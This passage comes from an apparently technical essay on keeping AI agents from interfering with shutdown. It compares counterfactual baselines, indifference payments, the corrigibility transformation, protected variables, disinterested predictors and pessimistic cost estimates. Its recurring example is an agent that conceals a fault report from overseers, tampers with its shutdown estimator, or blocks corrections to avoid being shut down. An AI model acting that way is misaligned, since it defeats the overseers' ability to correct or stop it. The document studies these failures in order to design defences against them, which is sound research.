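A planner can also exploit errors in its current model without changing the model. An earlier version of the reward-tampering paper discusses systems that "cheat the world model" by finding plans that their model overrates. It explains that the argument against belief tampering treats the planner and the model as one agent. If the planner counts as an agent by itself, the model is part of its environment, and the planner may have bad incentives toward the model. The paper suggests these failures may be fairly harmless, because plans based on a mistaken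 model usually don't work. An error in the baseline estimate is more worrying. If the estimator misreads reports in an unfamiliar format, an agent could put the fault report into that format, conceal it from the overseers and continue its task. The task would go just as well as if the estimate were correct.

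## Basing the estimate on something the agent cannot influence

Under current-model evaluation, the estimate can still depend on whom the agent asks, and a planner that anticipates a correction may block it. Designers could instead predict what would have happened under a policy the agent does not follow, compensate the agent for changes, leave some effects out of its score, or give the prediction to a system with no stake in the plan. Researchers developed these remedies for other problems, so what follows about shutdown is inference.

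### What a fixed policy would have led to

Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing a safe policy in advance and scoring the agent with a "counterfactual reward function", the reward function it would have had under that policy. In the fault-report example, the safe policy might be "report every fault to the supervisor on duty and wait". The baseline is then the chance that the overseers would shut down an agent that followed this policy, which the real agent's behavior does not affect.

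They represent this design with a twin diagram, in which most variables appear twice, once for what happens and once for what would have happened under the safe policy. The score is calculated using the state of the world from the actual half and the reward function from the hypothetical half. No arrow runs from the agent's actions to the hypothetical half, so the agent can learn about that reward function but can't change it. Claim 5 in their paper is that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. The claim depends on assumptions like those for current-model evaluation.

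Basing the estimate on the safe policy removes the gain from choosing a lenient supervisor. Waiting for the night supervisor and then concealing the report scored 8 when the estimator used the first answer it received. The safe policy reports to the day supervisor, so the baseline stays at 0.6 and the same plan scores 9 − 1 − 10 = −2. The agent no longer gains from persuasion either, for the same reason.

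Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a formula for this kind of counterfactual. For shutdown it becomes

b(h) = Σ_s P(s | h) P(shutdown | s, π_safe),

where h is the agent's history so far, s is a possible starting state of the world and π_safe is the safe policy. The agent uses its history only to work out how the world started, then asks what the safe policy would have led to from there. They prove that the agent's choice of policy can't shift the expected value of such an estimate.

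The starting state s has to include relevant facts, such as whether the fault will occur. Suppose one run in ten develops the fault by chance, and the overseers shut the agent down with probability 0.6 if they see it and 0.1 otherwise. If s omits whether the fault will occur, the baseline is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15, even in a run where the fault has already appeared. In that run, leaving the report visible scores 4 − 9 = −5, and concealing it scores 9 − 1 = 8. The designer can remove this incentive to conceal the report by treating the fault as settled before the run begins, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do with a random check in one of their examples.

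The safe policy doesn't have to perform the task well. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. It earns reward for drinks sold to people with wristbands, so it gives everyone a wristband. They change the reward to depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Always checking ID would be a bad policy to follow, with an expected reward of −1, but it would reveal who is an adult. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

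Developers can also run a safe policy on some jobs and record how often shutdown follows. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can learn the counterfactual from experience if people respond the same way in the actual and hypothetical cases. As an alternative, they consider having the agent infer people's true preferences directly, which requires the designer to specify how people's feedback relates to those preferences. If the specification assumes honest feedback, the agent will misinterpret feedback it has tampered with.

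### What the safe policy leaves open

An agent that can't change the baseline may still benefit from learning it. With the repaired penalty, learning the overseers' policy in the memo example raises the agent's expected score by 0.5, whether the agent opens the memo or badgers a supervisor until they answer. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user, and the penalty discourages this only if the interrogation changes the chance of shutdown. With the original penalty, the agent would still leave the memo closed, so the repair is needed even when the safe policy is used.

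The agent may also disregard a real change of mind. Suppose the overseers notice an unusual fault in the agent's work and become 95% likely to shut it down. They would not have seen the fault under the safe policy, so the baseline stays at 0.6. If the agent leaves the report visible, it now scores 0.5 − 7 = −6.5. If it blurs the report until the chance of shutdown falls back to 0.6, it scores 4. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to undo the overseers' justified reaction. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge a related limit, which is that this kind of counterfactual does not suit designers who want people to control the agent through their actions in the actual world.

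The penalty can also apply to honest improvements. Suppose the agent repairs the fault and reports both the fault and the repair, and the overseers would then shut it down with probability 0.2. The safe policy only reports and waits, so the baseline is still 0.6, and the repair scores 8 − 8 = 0. The agent would do better to leave the fault alone and score 4. A designer could add honest repairs to the safe policy, but would have to foresee which ones matter.

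Finally, the agent could tamper with the program that calculates the counterfactual. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend judging plans by the current version of that program, which is another use of current-model evaluation. They also suggest designing the agent to ignore future changes to the program when it plans. If the counterfactual estimates caused problems, developers could then replace the program with one that returns whatever value they set, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

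### Compensating the agent for a change

An indifference method adjusts an agent's reward so that the agent neither gains nor loses from some event. One such method, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call a corrective reward, pays the agent when its reward function changes from R to R′. The payment is

C = V\*(R) − V(R′),

where V\*(R) is the best score the agent could have expected under the old function and V(R′) is what it expects under the new one. They prove that the agent will act optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it.

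The method also applies to changes in the estimator, because these changes alter the agent's scoring rule. The table assumes that the agent's penalty comes from whichever estimator is in use at the time.

| Change in the estimate | Best score before | Best score after | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tampers, from 0.6 to 0.1 | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| The developers make a correction, from 0.1 to 0.6 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

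Tampering lowers the agent's score by 1, and the compensatory reward cancels the gain, so the agent ends up with 3 instead of 4. It also has no reason to block the correction, because it scores 9 either way. But the agent has the same drawbacks as a change-ignoring planner, including indifference to accidental damage.

The compensatory reward depends on a forecast, which the agent may be able to distort. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) recounts this objection to an early indifference proposal, under which an agent could gain by making itself expect a high score just before a shutdown. If the agent in the table convinced itself that its best score before the correction was 90, it would receive 86 instead of 5. It would then have an incentive to distort its forecast of task value instead of the baseline estimate. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the problem by assuming that the agent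 knows and uses the true model of the world.

The payment rule is also unstable, because an agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it. The suggested fix is to subtract slightly less than the full value of V(R′), which gives the agent a small reason to keep the rule. But this also gives it a small reason to want a lenient estimator, so tampering that takes very little effort could become worthwhile again.

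### Acting as if every run were audited

Another indifference method makes an agent behave as if some event Z could never happen. The designer gives the agent the same reward c whenever Z occurs, and its ordinary reward R otherwise:

R′ = I_Z c + (1 − I_Z) R.

I_Z is 1 if Z occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can't affect its reward if Z occurs, so it plans only for the cases where Z doesn't occur. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare the agent to a gambler who will bet on tails at any odds because their winnings are fixed if the coin lands heads. The agent must not be able to influence the probability of Z. Most corrections to an estimator therefore can't serve as Z, because an agent could make a correction less likely by deleting the logs that contain evidence of the mistake.

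A random audit is more suitable. In the concert example, a human checks the ID of about 1% of the people to whom the robot might have given the wrong wristband. If the robot earns its ordinary reward only when a human checks, it acts as if a human will always check. Developers could similarly pick one run in a hundred at random, have auditors estimate the baseline from records the agent can't reach, and give a fixed reward in the other 99. Altering the estimator and concealing the report would score −2 in an audited run and would not affect the reward in the others. The agent would therefore leave the report visible, however rare the audits were.

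One drawback is that a system learning by trial and error would learn nothing from 99% of its runs. The auditors would also have to estimate a baseline that nobody can observe, though they would have no reason to bias their estimate in the agent's favour.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's proposal builds on indifference but is meant to avoid its problem with beliefs. It changes an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates, including shutdown, without performing worse before an update arrives. The agent gets the option to reject any update at no cost. Each time it acts, it receives an immediate reward equal to the long-run value it would expect from that action if it rejected updates, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them:

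R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + δ · 1(i = 1).

Here, s is the state, a is the action, and i is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them. Q is the predicted long-run value under the original goal, and the last term adds δ only when i is 1. The agent maximises this immediate reward and ignores later ones.

Suppose the estimator wrongly gives 0.1, developers are about to correct it, and sabotaging the update would reduce the agent's utility by 1. If the agent rejected the update, which would lose it nothing, it could conceal the report and expect a utility of 9. Sabotage would reduce this to 8 with no added benefit. Accepting the update gives 9 + δ, so the agent accepts it without sabotage. Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives no incentive to avoid updates sent through proper channels, and that it performs as well as the original goal until an update arrives. But the transformed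 goal adds no penalty of its own for blocking updates, so if a method of blocking them would lose the agent nothing, developers have to add a penalty.

Hudson argues that the transformation also removes the compensation scheme's incentive for an agent to manipulate its beliefs. The system can give the reward after the agent chooses an action but before the agent carries it out, so an action that inflates the agent's forecasts does so too late to affect that reward.

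Rewarding the agent early does not stop it from tampering with its baseline estimator, however. Suppose the original goal counts whatever penalty the later estimator computes. An accurate forecast for "alter the estimator, then conceal the report" is then 8, compared with 4 for leaving the report visible. The agent receives the 8 as soon as it chooses to tamper, because the forecast accurately predicts a distorted penalty.

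Hudson's theorem does not rule out this tampering. It requires that the original reward not depend on the agent's current goal. If the designer treats the estimator as part of the goal, the penalty breaks this condition. If the designer instead treats it as part of the environment, the theorem applies but preserves the actions that the original goal favoured, including tampering.

The transformation would work better if the original goal already used current-model evaluation, because tampering would then score −2 and the agent would still accept a correction to a faulty estimator.

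The forecasts come from a learned "critic", which may also have an incentive to distort them. Only the forecast for the action the agent takes can be tested, so a critic trained for accuracy might misstate its forecasts for other actions to steer the agent towards outcomes that are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two critics compete, so that neither gains from the agent's choice.

Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent could disable both a legitimate shutdown signal and an illegitimate one on the way to its goal. Agents trained with the transformation usually disabled only the illegitimate signal, while agents trained in other ways almost never showed this pattern. In the second, an agent picking fruit could trigger an update to its policy. The transformation came closest to the intended behaviour, though a large reward for being updated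 also worked well. Neither test included a baseline estimator that the agent could alter.

### Leaving out effects through a protected variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. People's political beliefs are an example. Instead of deciding which beliefs to reward, the designer can score each action as if the delicate variable had not responded to it:

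U(a, Z_ā).

U is the agent's score, a is the action it is considering, and Z_ā is the value the delicate variable Z would have had under a default action ā. An agent with this objective provably has no instrumental goal to control Z.

In one example, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designer protects the person's position, the agent judges the short path as though the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it ignores only its own effect on them.

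Farquhar and colleagues show that current-model evaluation and counterfactual reward functions are special cases of this approach. The first holds the protected variable at its current value, and the second holds it at the value it would have under a safe policy. The approach also lets a designer protect other things, such as the overseers' beliefs.

Concealing the fault report lowers the chance of shutdown by keeping the overseers uninformed. If the calculation protects the overseers' beliefs by holding them where they would be with the report visible, the calculated chance of shutdown stays at 0.6, and concealing the report scores 4, the same as leaving it visible. The agent is then indifferent between the two. If moving the report to a folder nobody reads added 0.1 to task value, the agent would move it, and the real chance of shutdown would fall to 0.1. Protecting only the baseline estimate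 avoids this, because the agent is still penalized for lowering the actual chance of shutdown.

Farquhar and colleagues call the missing assumption stability, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to do harm. They tested their approach in a simulation where a system recommended articles to ten types of user. Protecting users' preferences slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. Overseers' beliefs may be similarly unstable, since people who watch a system run safely through many minor faults may stop worrying about faults.

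It may also be impossible to separate the beliefs that need protection from those that don't. The simulation stored users' preferences separately from their loyalty to the service, so the researchers could protect one and not the other. But an overseer's belief that the backup system works affects whether they order repairs or approve more work, as well as whether they would shut the agent down. If the designer protects that belief, the agent gains nothing from giving the overseer useful information about the backup, but if it is left unprotected, the agent can make shutdown less likely by exaggerating how well the backup works. Protecting only the belief "this fault does not justify a shutdown" would help if every influence on the decision passed through that belief, which is rarely the case.

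Even with a clean separation, the effects that bypass a protected variable are hard to measure. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't isolate them when an agent acts over several steps. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions, which here means a model of how the overseers' beliefs would have developed.

### A predictor with no stake in the plan

The remedies so far change what the agent gains from a distorted estimate. Another option is to get the estimate from a system that has nothing to gain from distorting it. The research organisation LawZero is developing one called Scientist AI, whose central component assigns probabilities to statements about the world. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical account by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. The laws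 of physics predict where an apple will fall without favouring any landing place, and LawZero aims to build a predictor that is similarly neutral.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make this idea precise. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves every event's prior probability (its probability before the predictor sees any data). A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

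Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ, where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y if x is true. It may consider one future more likely than another because of the evidence or the prior, but not because of a preference. They prove that exact Bayesian predictions have this property.

A consequence-invariant predictor can still steer outcomes in some ways. In one example from the paper, a point moves left or right at random, and publishing a prediction of "right" makes a move to the right more likely. The predictor can't steer the point to a chosen spot on one side, because swapping left and right would then change the predictor's behaviour. It could still steer the point towards the centre, which stays the same when left and right are swapped.

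A real predictor would satisfy the definition only approximately, so Bengio and colleagues also require that no part of training reward or select a predictor because of the effects of its predictions. Training a baseline estimator on the interference penalty would break this rule, and could bias its estimates much as rewarding high grades biased Africa and Ting's models.

The training data also separate facts from claims. If a night supervisor writes that a fault is harmless, the predictor learns only that the supervisor wrote this. A predictor trained this way would have less reason to accept the first answer it received.

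### How far the safety result reaches

The main theorem in the paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

A predictor is "dangerous" here if using it, even with a safety filter, would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar prediction error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, if a harm needs 10,000 specific errors and 1% of predictors make each one independently of the others, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because nothing in training selects for harm. Nobody can calculate either number directly, and testing could show that R is large but could not confirm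 that it is small.

This argument is weaker for a baseline estimator. A single estimate of 0.1 instead of 0.6 can make concealing one fault report worthwhile. If 1% of predictors made that error, the comparable share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. One of their examples is a system escaping human oversight, which might require many low estimates. The theorem offers little protection against harm from an occasional low estimate.

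LawZero also says that the case does not cover honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. If an agent used such a predictor as its baseline estimator, its planner would still be optimizing for low penalties. The planner could edit the estimator or feed it false reports, so the designer would still need current-model evaluation.

### When the prediction affects the decision

Training for accuracy alone can create an incentive if people act on the predictions. Suppose the overseers see the estimate and trust it. If it reads 0.1 they will shut the agent down with probability 0.1, and if it reads 0.6 they will do so with probability 0.6. Both estimates are accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues express this as a consistency condition,

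q = Q(shutdown | publishing q),

which may have several solutions or none.

If developers trained the estimator on the accuracy of its published forecasts, it could learn to prefer a forecast of 0.1 to one of 0.6. An accurate forecast q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.24 at 0.6. The estimator would make smaller errors by encouraging the overseers to let the agent run, even though nobody had rewarded it for that.

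Scientist AI's training is meant to remove the incentive to distort predictions. It uses a fixed dataset, so the results of published predictions can't influence the training run that produced them. The predictor learns to answer questions of the form "what would happen if you published q?" for different values of q. If several answers are consistent, a separate program chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering these hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

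The incentive to distort predictions may be easier to avoid when estimating a baseline. The baseline is supposed to exclude the agent's influence, so the designer can ask for a prediction of what the overseers would do if they saw no estimate, and withhold the estimate until they have decided. The overseers would then have to decide without its help.

### Comparing the remedies

The table covers this section's remedies along with the repaired penalty and current-model evaluation. "Yes" means the remedy removes the distortion's cause or the agent's gain from it, if the remedy's assumptions hold. The widest coverage would probably come from combining a baseline from a safe policy, an estimator trained without the penalty, current-model evaluation and the repaired penalty, though even this would not correct an accidental error.

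| Remedy | Model tampering | Avoiding or selecting evidence | Biased weighing | Persuasion | Unsought error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired penalty | No | Avoiding only | No | No | No |
| Current-model evaluation | Yes | No | No | No | No, and the agent may block a correction |
| Baseline from a safe policy | Only with current-model evaluation | Yes, with the repaired penalty | No | Yes | No |
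| Corrective payments | Yes, if forecasts of value are sound | No | No | No | No, but the agent has no reason to block a correction |
| Random outside audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if auditors count it as interference | No |
| Corrigibility transformation | No | No | No | No | No, but the agent accepts corrections |
| Protecting overseers' beliefs | No | No | No | Yes, if the beliefs can be separated | No |
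| Predictor with no stake | No | Partly | Yes | Only if the question excludes the agent's influence | No |

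## How penalties come out too low without any motive

Estimates of interference would still contain accidental errors even if a designer combined all of these remedies, and choosing between plans makes these errors worse. Some estimates are too high and others too low. An agent that looks for a low penalty is more likely to pick a plan whose estimate is too low, even if it has no motive to get the estimate wrong.

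### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average.

Suppose an agent has 100 plans that all interfere equally, and its estimate of each plan's interference has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The lowest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so if the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.25 too low on average.

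An error of this size matters in the fault-report example. Suppose the agent could conceal the report at any of 100 moments, and the estimator makes a separate baseline estimate for each. The true baseline is always 0.6 and concealment always lowers the chance of shutdown to 0.1, so concealment at any moment is really worth 9 − 10 = −1. The lowest of the 100 baseline estimates averages about 0.35. With that estimate, the gap appears to be 0.25 and the penalty 5, so concealment appears to score 4, the same as leaving the report visible.

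| Moments to choose from | Average error in the lowest estimate | Chance that some concealment plan appears to beat a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 10 | −0.15 | 6% |
| 100 | −0.25 | 46% |
| 1,000 | −0.32 | 99.8% |

A planner that searches more widely is therefore more likely to conceal the report, although its estimator is no less accurate. This happens only if the errors differ between plans. If the estimator made a single baseline estimate for the whole job, the chance would stay at 0.6% no matter how many moments the agent considered.

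The curse is also weaker when the plans differ widely in how much they interfere, because a plan that interferes much less than the others will usually be chosen for that reason and not because its penalty was underestimated. Smith and Winkler's simulations showed this pattern, which still held after they corrected an error in the original figures in 2007.

Current-model evaluation doesn't help, because the current estimator already gives 0.35 for the chosen moment. A safe-policy baseline has the same weakness if the agent has to estimate what that policy would have led to.

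Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". An unusually low estimate is more likely than others to contain a large error, so the agent should move it towards what is typical for such plans. If true baselines average 0.6, and the baselines and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent should move each estimate halfway to 0.6. An estimate of 0.35 becomes 0.475, the penalty becomes 7.5, and concealment scores 1.5, which is too low for the agent to choose it. The adjustment works only if the agent knows roughly how much baselines vary and how large its errors are.

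### Cost estimates in safe reinforcement learning

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have measured a similar effect in trained systems. They train an agent to earn reward while keeping some cost, such as collisions or speeding, below a limit. A network called a cost critic predicts the future cost of each action. Many methods multiply this prediction by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The weight, which plays much the same role as λ, rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't.

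Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the critic's predictions come out too low. Suppose each prediction is the true cost Q plus an error ε that averages zero. An agent that minimizes predicted cost also selects for negative errors:

E[minₐ (Q(a) + ε(a))] ≤ minₐ Q(a).

The critic then learns from its own predictions about later steps, so a low value at one step lowers the values it predicts for earlier steps. Wu and colleagues expect larger errors in off-policy methods, which learn from data that earlier versions of the agent collected.

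To check this, they trained an agent with a standard off-policy method and, at intervals during training, estimated its true cost by running it for 100 episodes. The critic's cost predictions were far too low, and the agent often exceeded the limit. They also point out that errors in cost do more harm than errors in reward. An agent can choose well with inaccurate reward estimates if they rank its options correctly, but it needs accurate cost estimates to stay within a limit. The interference penalty is sensitive to errors in the same way, because the agent weighs the size of the gap against task value.

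The effect also occurs without off-policy data. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the cost estimates of two other common methods with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated cost in several environments.

A study from October 2026, Shmueli and Shperberg's *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, comes closer to an agent that plans with a predictive model. They trained teams of agents mostly on episodes simulated by a learned world model, then compared simulated with real costs over 14 steps. The model underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs, and the exception had almost no real cost. It missed about a third of the real cost both in a StarCraft battle, where the cost was units lost, and in a task where a simulated running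 robot had a speed limit.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from selection and how much from other faults in the model. But errors unrelated to the agents' training would probably not have gone so consistently in one direction.

Shmueli and Shperberg also divided the gap between real and simulated cost into two parts: error in predicting the cost of the current step and error in predicting what happens next. In the StarCraft battle, the first part was under 1% of the real cost. This suggests that testing a baseline estimator on descriptions of single situations could miss much of the problem. The estimator might accurately predict how overseers respond to a visible fault, while the agent's general model wrongly predicts which faults they will see.

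Their remedy is to adjust the weight on cost using measured costs. In the StarCraft battle, teams trained this way lost 2.05 units on average, compared with 2.49 when the weight depended on simulated costs, and both won 95% of battles. With only three runs of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. The remedy is also hard to apply to shutdown, because nobody can measure the baseline after the agent has interfered. And it can fail if the model doesn't predict that an action is unsafe. Shmueli and Shperberg describe a case where the weight rises forever while the agent stays unsafe, because the agent can't tell from the model which action would reduce the cost.

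### A model trained to be optimistic

The critic or model in these experiments was meant to be accurate, but in *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train a model that is optimistic by design. They note that a more accurate model doesn't always lead to better decisions, since an agent may seek out the few situations where the model is wrong. They therefore train the model and the agent's policy on one shared objective, which rewards simulated runs for looking realistic and for earning a high return.

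In an environment with chance events, the best model by this standard isn't the true one. If p(τ) is the true probability of a run τ and R(τ) is its return, the model that maximizes the objective gives the run a probability

q(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ p(τ′)R(τ′).

The model therefore exaggerates the probability of runs that pay well. Suppose a run is worth 10 if the agent finishes its task and 1 if the overseers shut it down (the method requires positive rewards). With the fault report visible, the true chance of shutdown is 0.6, but the model gives

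(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10) ≈ 0.13.

The model estimates the chance of shutdown if the agent conceals the report at about 0.01 instead of 0.1. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.12, and with λ = 20 the penalty falls from 10 to 2.4. The true gain in expected reward from concealment is 4.5, so the penalty no longer deters an agent that has learned this from experience. An agent that forecast its reward with the same optimistic model would expect to gain only about 1.1, so the penalty would still deter it. The skew is therefore most dangerous when the penalty is based on the optimistic model but the reward forecast is more accurate.

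Eysenbach and colleagues saw this optimism in their experiments. In a small grid world where random noise pushed the agent in every direction equally, the learned model predicted that the noise would push the agent towards the goal. The agent learned faster than one trained with the true model. In a simulated pushing task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it.

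Their full method counters this optimism by subtracting reward for simulated events that a second network, a classifier, identifies as unrealistic. With a perfect classifier, the result never exceeds the logarithm of the agent's true expected return. But the deduction discouraged exploration, so they left it out of the policy's objective in their larger robot experiments. In a drawer-opening task, this version still predicted returns more accurately than a standard method that trained its model only to fit the data. The standard method's very high predictions suggested that its policy was exploiting errors in the model. Training a model only for accuracy therefore doesn't protect against an agent that searches the model for favorable errors.

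If a baseline estimator shared such a model, the training objective would make its estimates too low, even though no planner had chosen to lower them. This falls between an accidental error and biased weighing of evidence, since the agent's rewards cause the error but the agent doesn't need to know about it.

### Pessimistic estimates

The usual remedy for low penalty estimates is to raise them on purpose. Wu and colleagues train several critics from different starting points and use their average prediction plus k times the standard deviation of their predictions, so the estimate rises when the critics disagree. A larger k generally reduced penalties, but too large a k also reduced reward. With k set to zero, the agent never learned to keep penalties within the limit on two of the tasks.

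Disagreement among estimators is a less reliable guide when costs are rare. In one navigation task where the agent seldom incurred a cost, raising the estimates still did not make them too high early in training. Shutdowns may be rare too, and baseline estimators trained on very few of them could all produce the same low estimate.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a single critic to overestimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. Training raises the critic's estimates for actions the current policy favors and lowers them for actions already in the data. Before each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. This favors actions whose risk is underestimated (the optimizer's curse), so the critic has to overestimate by enough to compensate.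 The method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods. Stricter safety limits slowed learning, and some failures occurred even with the limit at zero because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

Raising estimates selectively works better than raising them all by the same amount. Gao and colleagues add cost only near states that have proved unsafe before, and reduce the addition if the critic starts to overestimate. This brought the average error close to zero. When they added a fixed amount everywhere, the agents earned less reward, and an addition of 5 led to more violations than an addition of 3. Taking the higher of two critics' predictions reduced the error but did not remove it, because the two critics tended to make the same mistakes.

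Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, take the highest of four predictions of an action's cost and make the action less likely if that prediction exceeds the remaining cost budget. On a simulated four-legged robot, cost fell by 74% and reward rose by 31%. On a two-legged one, cost fell by 81%, but reward fell by 39%. They also checked how often a prediction was at least as high as the next step's cost plus the predicted cost after that. Taking the highest prediction instead of the average made this happen more often in three environments and slightly less often in two.

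Other methods are cautious in particular situations. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises cost estimates for actions that are unsafe or unlike anything in the training data. This would help if an agent put a fault report into an unfamiliar format to get a lower estimate. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has the agent switch to a known safe policy, at some loss of performance, when it might exceed its limit under a pessimistic estimate. For shutdown, the equivalent policy would be to report the fault and wait.

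### Which direction is cautious?

In these experiments, a higher cost estimate is always the cautious one, but a higher baseline estimate isn't. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that an assumption can be conservative for one purpose and not for another. Suppose a designer raises b from 0.6 to 0.8 to be safe. The penalty for concealment rises to 14. But leaving the report visible is now penalized too, because the chance of shutdown is still 0.6, and its score falls from 4 to 0. This gives the agent a reason to exaggerate the fault until the chance of shutdown reaches 0.8, which would score 2.

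The designer should therefore be pessimistic about the gap rather than the baseline. Suppose three estimators give baselines of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and concealment produces gaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent's penalty would be based on the largest gap. Leaving the report visible produces no gap under any estimator, provided that each one also predicts the chance of shutdown under that plan.

This version also makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose a routine progress update changes the chance of shutdown by 0.01, but one estimator estimates the change at 0.1. The agent would receive a penalty of 2 for sending the update, half of what it can earn honestly, and might stop sending updates that overseers want. Too heavy a penalty can have a similar effect. When Shmueli and Shperberg fixed the weight on cost at five times the level that balanced cost and reward, their StarCraft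 teams avoided combat and won no battles.

A less restrictive option is for the agent to choose a plan with one estimator and check it with another. If their errors are independent, the second estimate for the chosen plan averages the correct 0.6 instead of 0.35, and concealment fails the check. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second estimate is still about 0.125 too low. The check also weakens if the planner can search for plans that pass it. An agent that ranked 100 plans by the average of two independent estimates would again pick one whose estimate was too low, by about 0.18.

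Designers can also stop the task's rewards from changing the estimator during training. Neural networks learn by following gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter to improve a score, and a designer can block the gradients from one part of that score. Kwon and colleagues block gradients when they align the policy's view of a situation with the world model's, so that the alignment changes only the policy's view. A designer could similarly train a baseline estimator only on overseers' recorded decisions, with no gradients from the task reward or the penalty. This would prevent the kind of optimism that Eysenbach and colleagues built in, but the planner could still select plans that the estimator happened to misjudge.

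### A test that varies the stakes

An observer can't easily check a low estimate against the truth, because the baseline is counterfactual. But what the agent gains from a low estimate should not affect the estimate, so the observer can change that gain, keep the evidence fixed, and see whether the estimate changes. For example, developers could show the estimator the same 100 fault reports with λ at 0 and at 20. An ordinary error would be the same in both conditions, while a motivated one should grow with λ. If the difference between the two estimates for each report had a standard deviation of about 0.14, the average difference over 100 reports would have a standard error of 0.014, so a shift of 0.05 would be easy to detect.

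The optimizer's curse also depends on the stakes, because an agent with a higher λ gives more weight to estimated penalties when ranking plans. Suppose the task values of 100 equally intrusive plans vary with a standard deviation of 2, and the estimates of interference have errors of 0.1 as before. The chosen plan's estimate would be about 0.06 too low on average with λ = 5, and about 0.18 too low with λ = 20. Someone who looked only at chosen plans could mistake this increase for the effect of a motive. The developers therefore have to compare estimates for a fixed set of cases rather than for whichever plan the agent chooses.

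The agent's stakes must not also be evidence about whether overseers will interrupt it. Overseers may really be less willing to interrupt an important job, in which case a lower baseline for that job is correct. Developers should therefore vary the stakes by changing the agent's reward or penalty, without changing how important the job is to the overseers.

An estimator that doesn't receive λ as an input would pass this test even if training had biased it. To detect that bias, developers would need a comparison like Africa and Ting's, between copies of the system trained with different stakes. The copies would need the same training data, since agents with different penalties would otherwise behave differently and collect different evidence.

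Reversing the stakes gives a clearer result than raising them. In the joint training example, the model estimated the chance of shutdown at 0.13 when finishing the task was worth 10 and shutdown was worth 1. If training swapped those rewards, the estimate would be 0.94, although the true chance was 0.6 in both cases. An accidental error would not change in this way. But a planner that deliberately skewed its estimates could produce the same reversal, so the test can show that the agent's rewards influence an estimate, but not whether they do so through training or through a plan.

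## What experiments on language models show

Several recent experiments come close to varying the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, though none of them concern forecasts of shutdown. They examine language models whose judgment of what people want or permit seems biased towards what training rewarded, or towards finishing the task.

### Training that conflicts with a later rule

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to behave one way and then instructed it to behave the opposite way. Training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests in one of the five set-ups, and for recommending a safe option, a gamble, an immediate payoff or a larger delayed payoff in the other four. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer.

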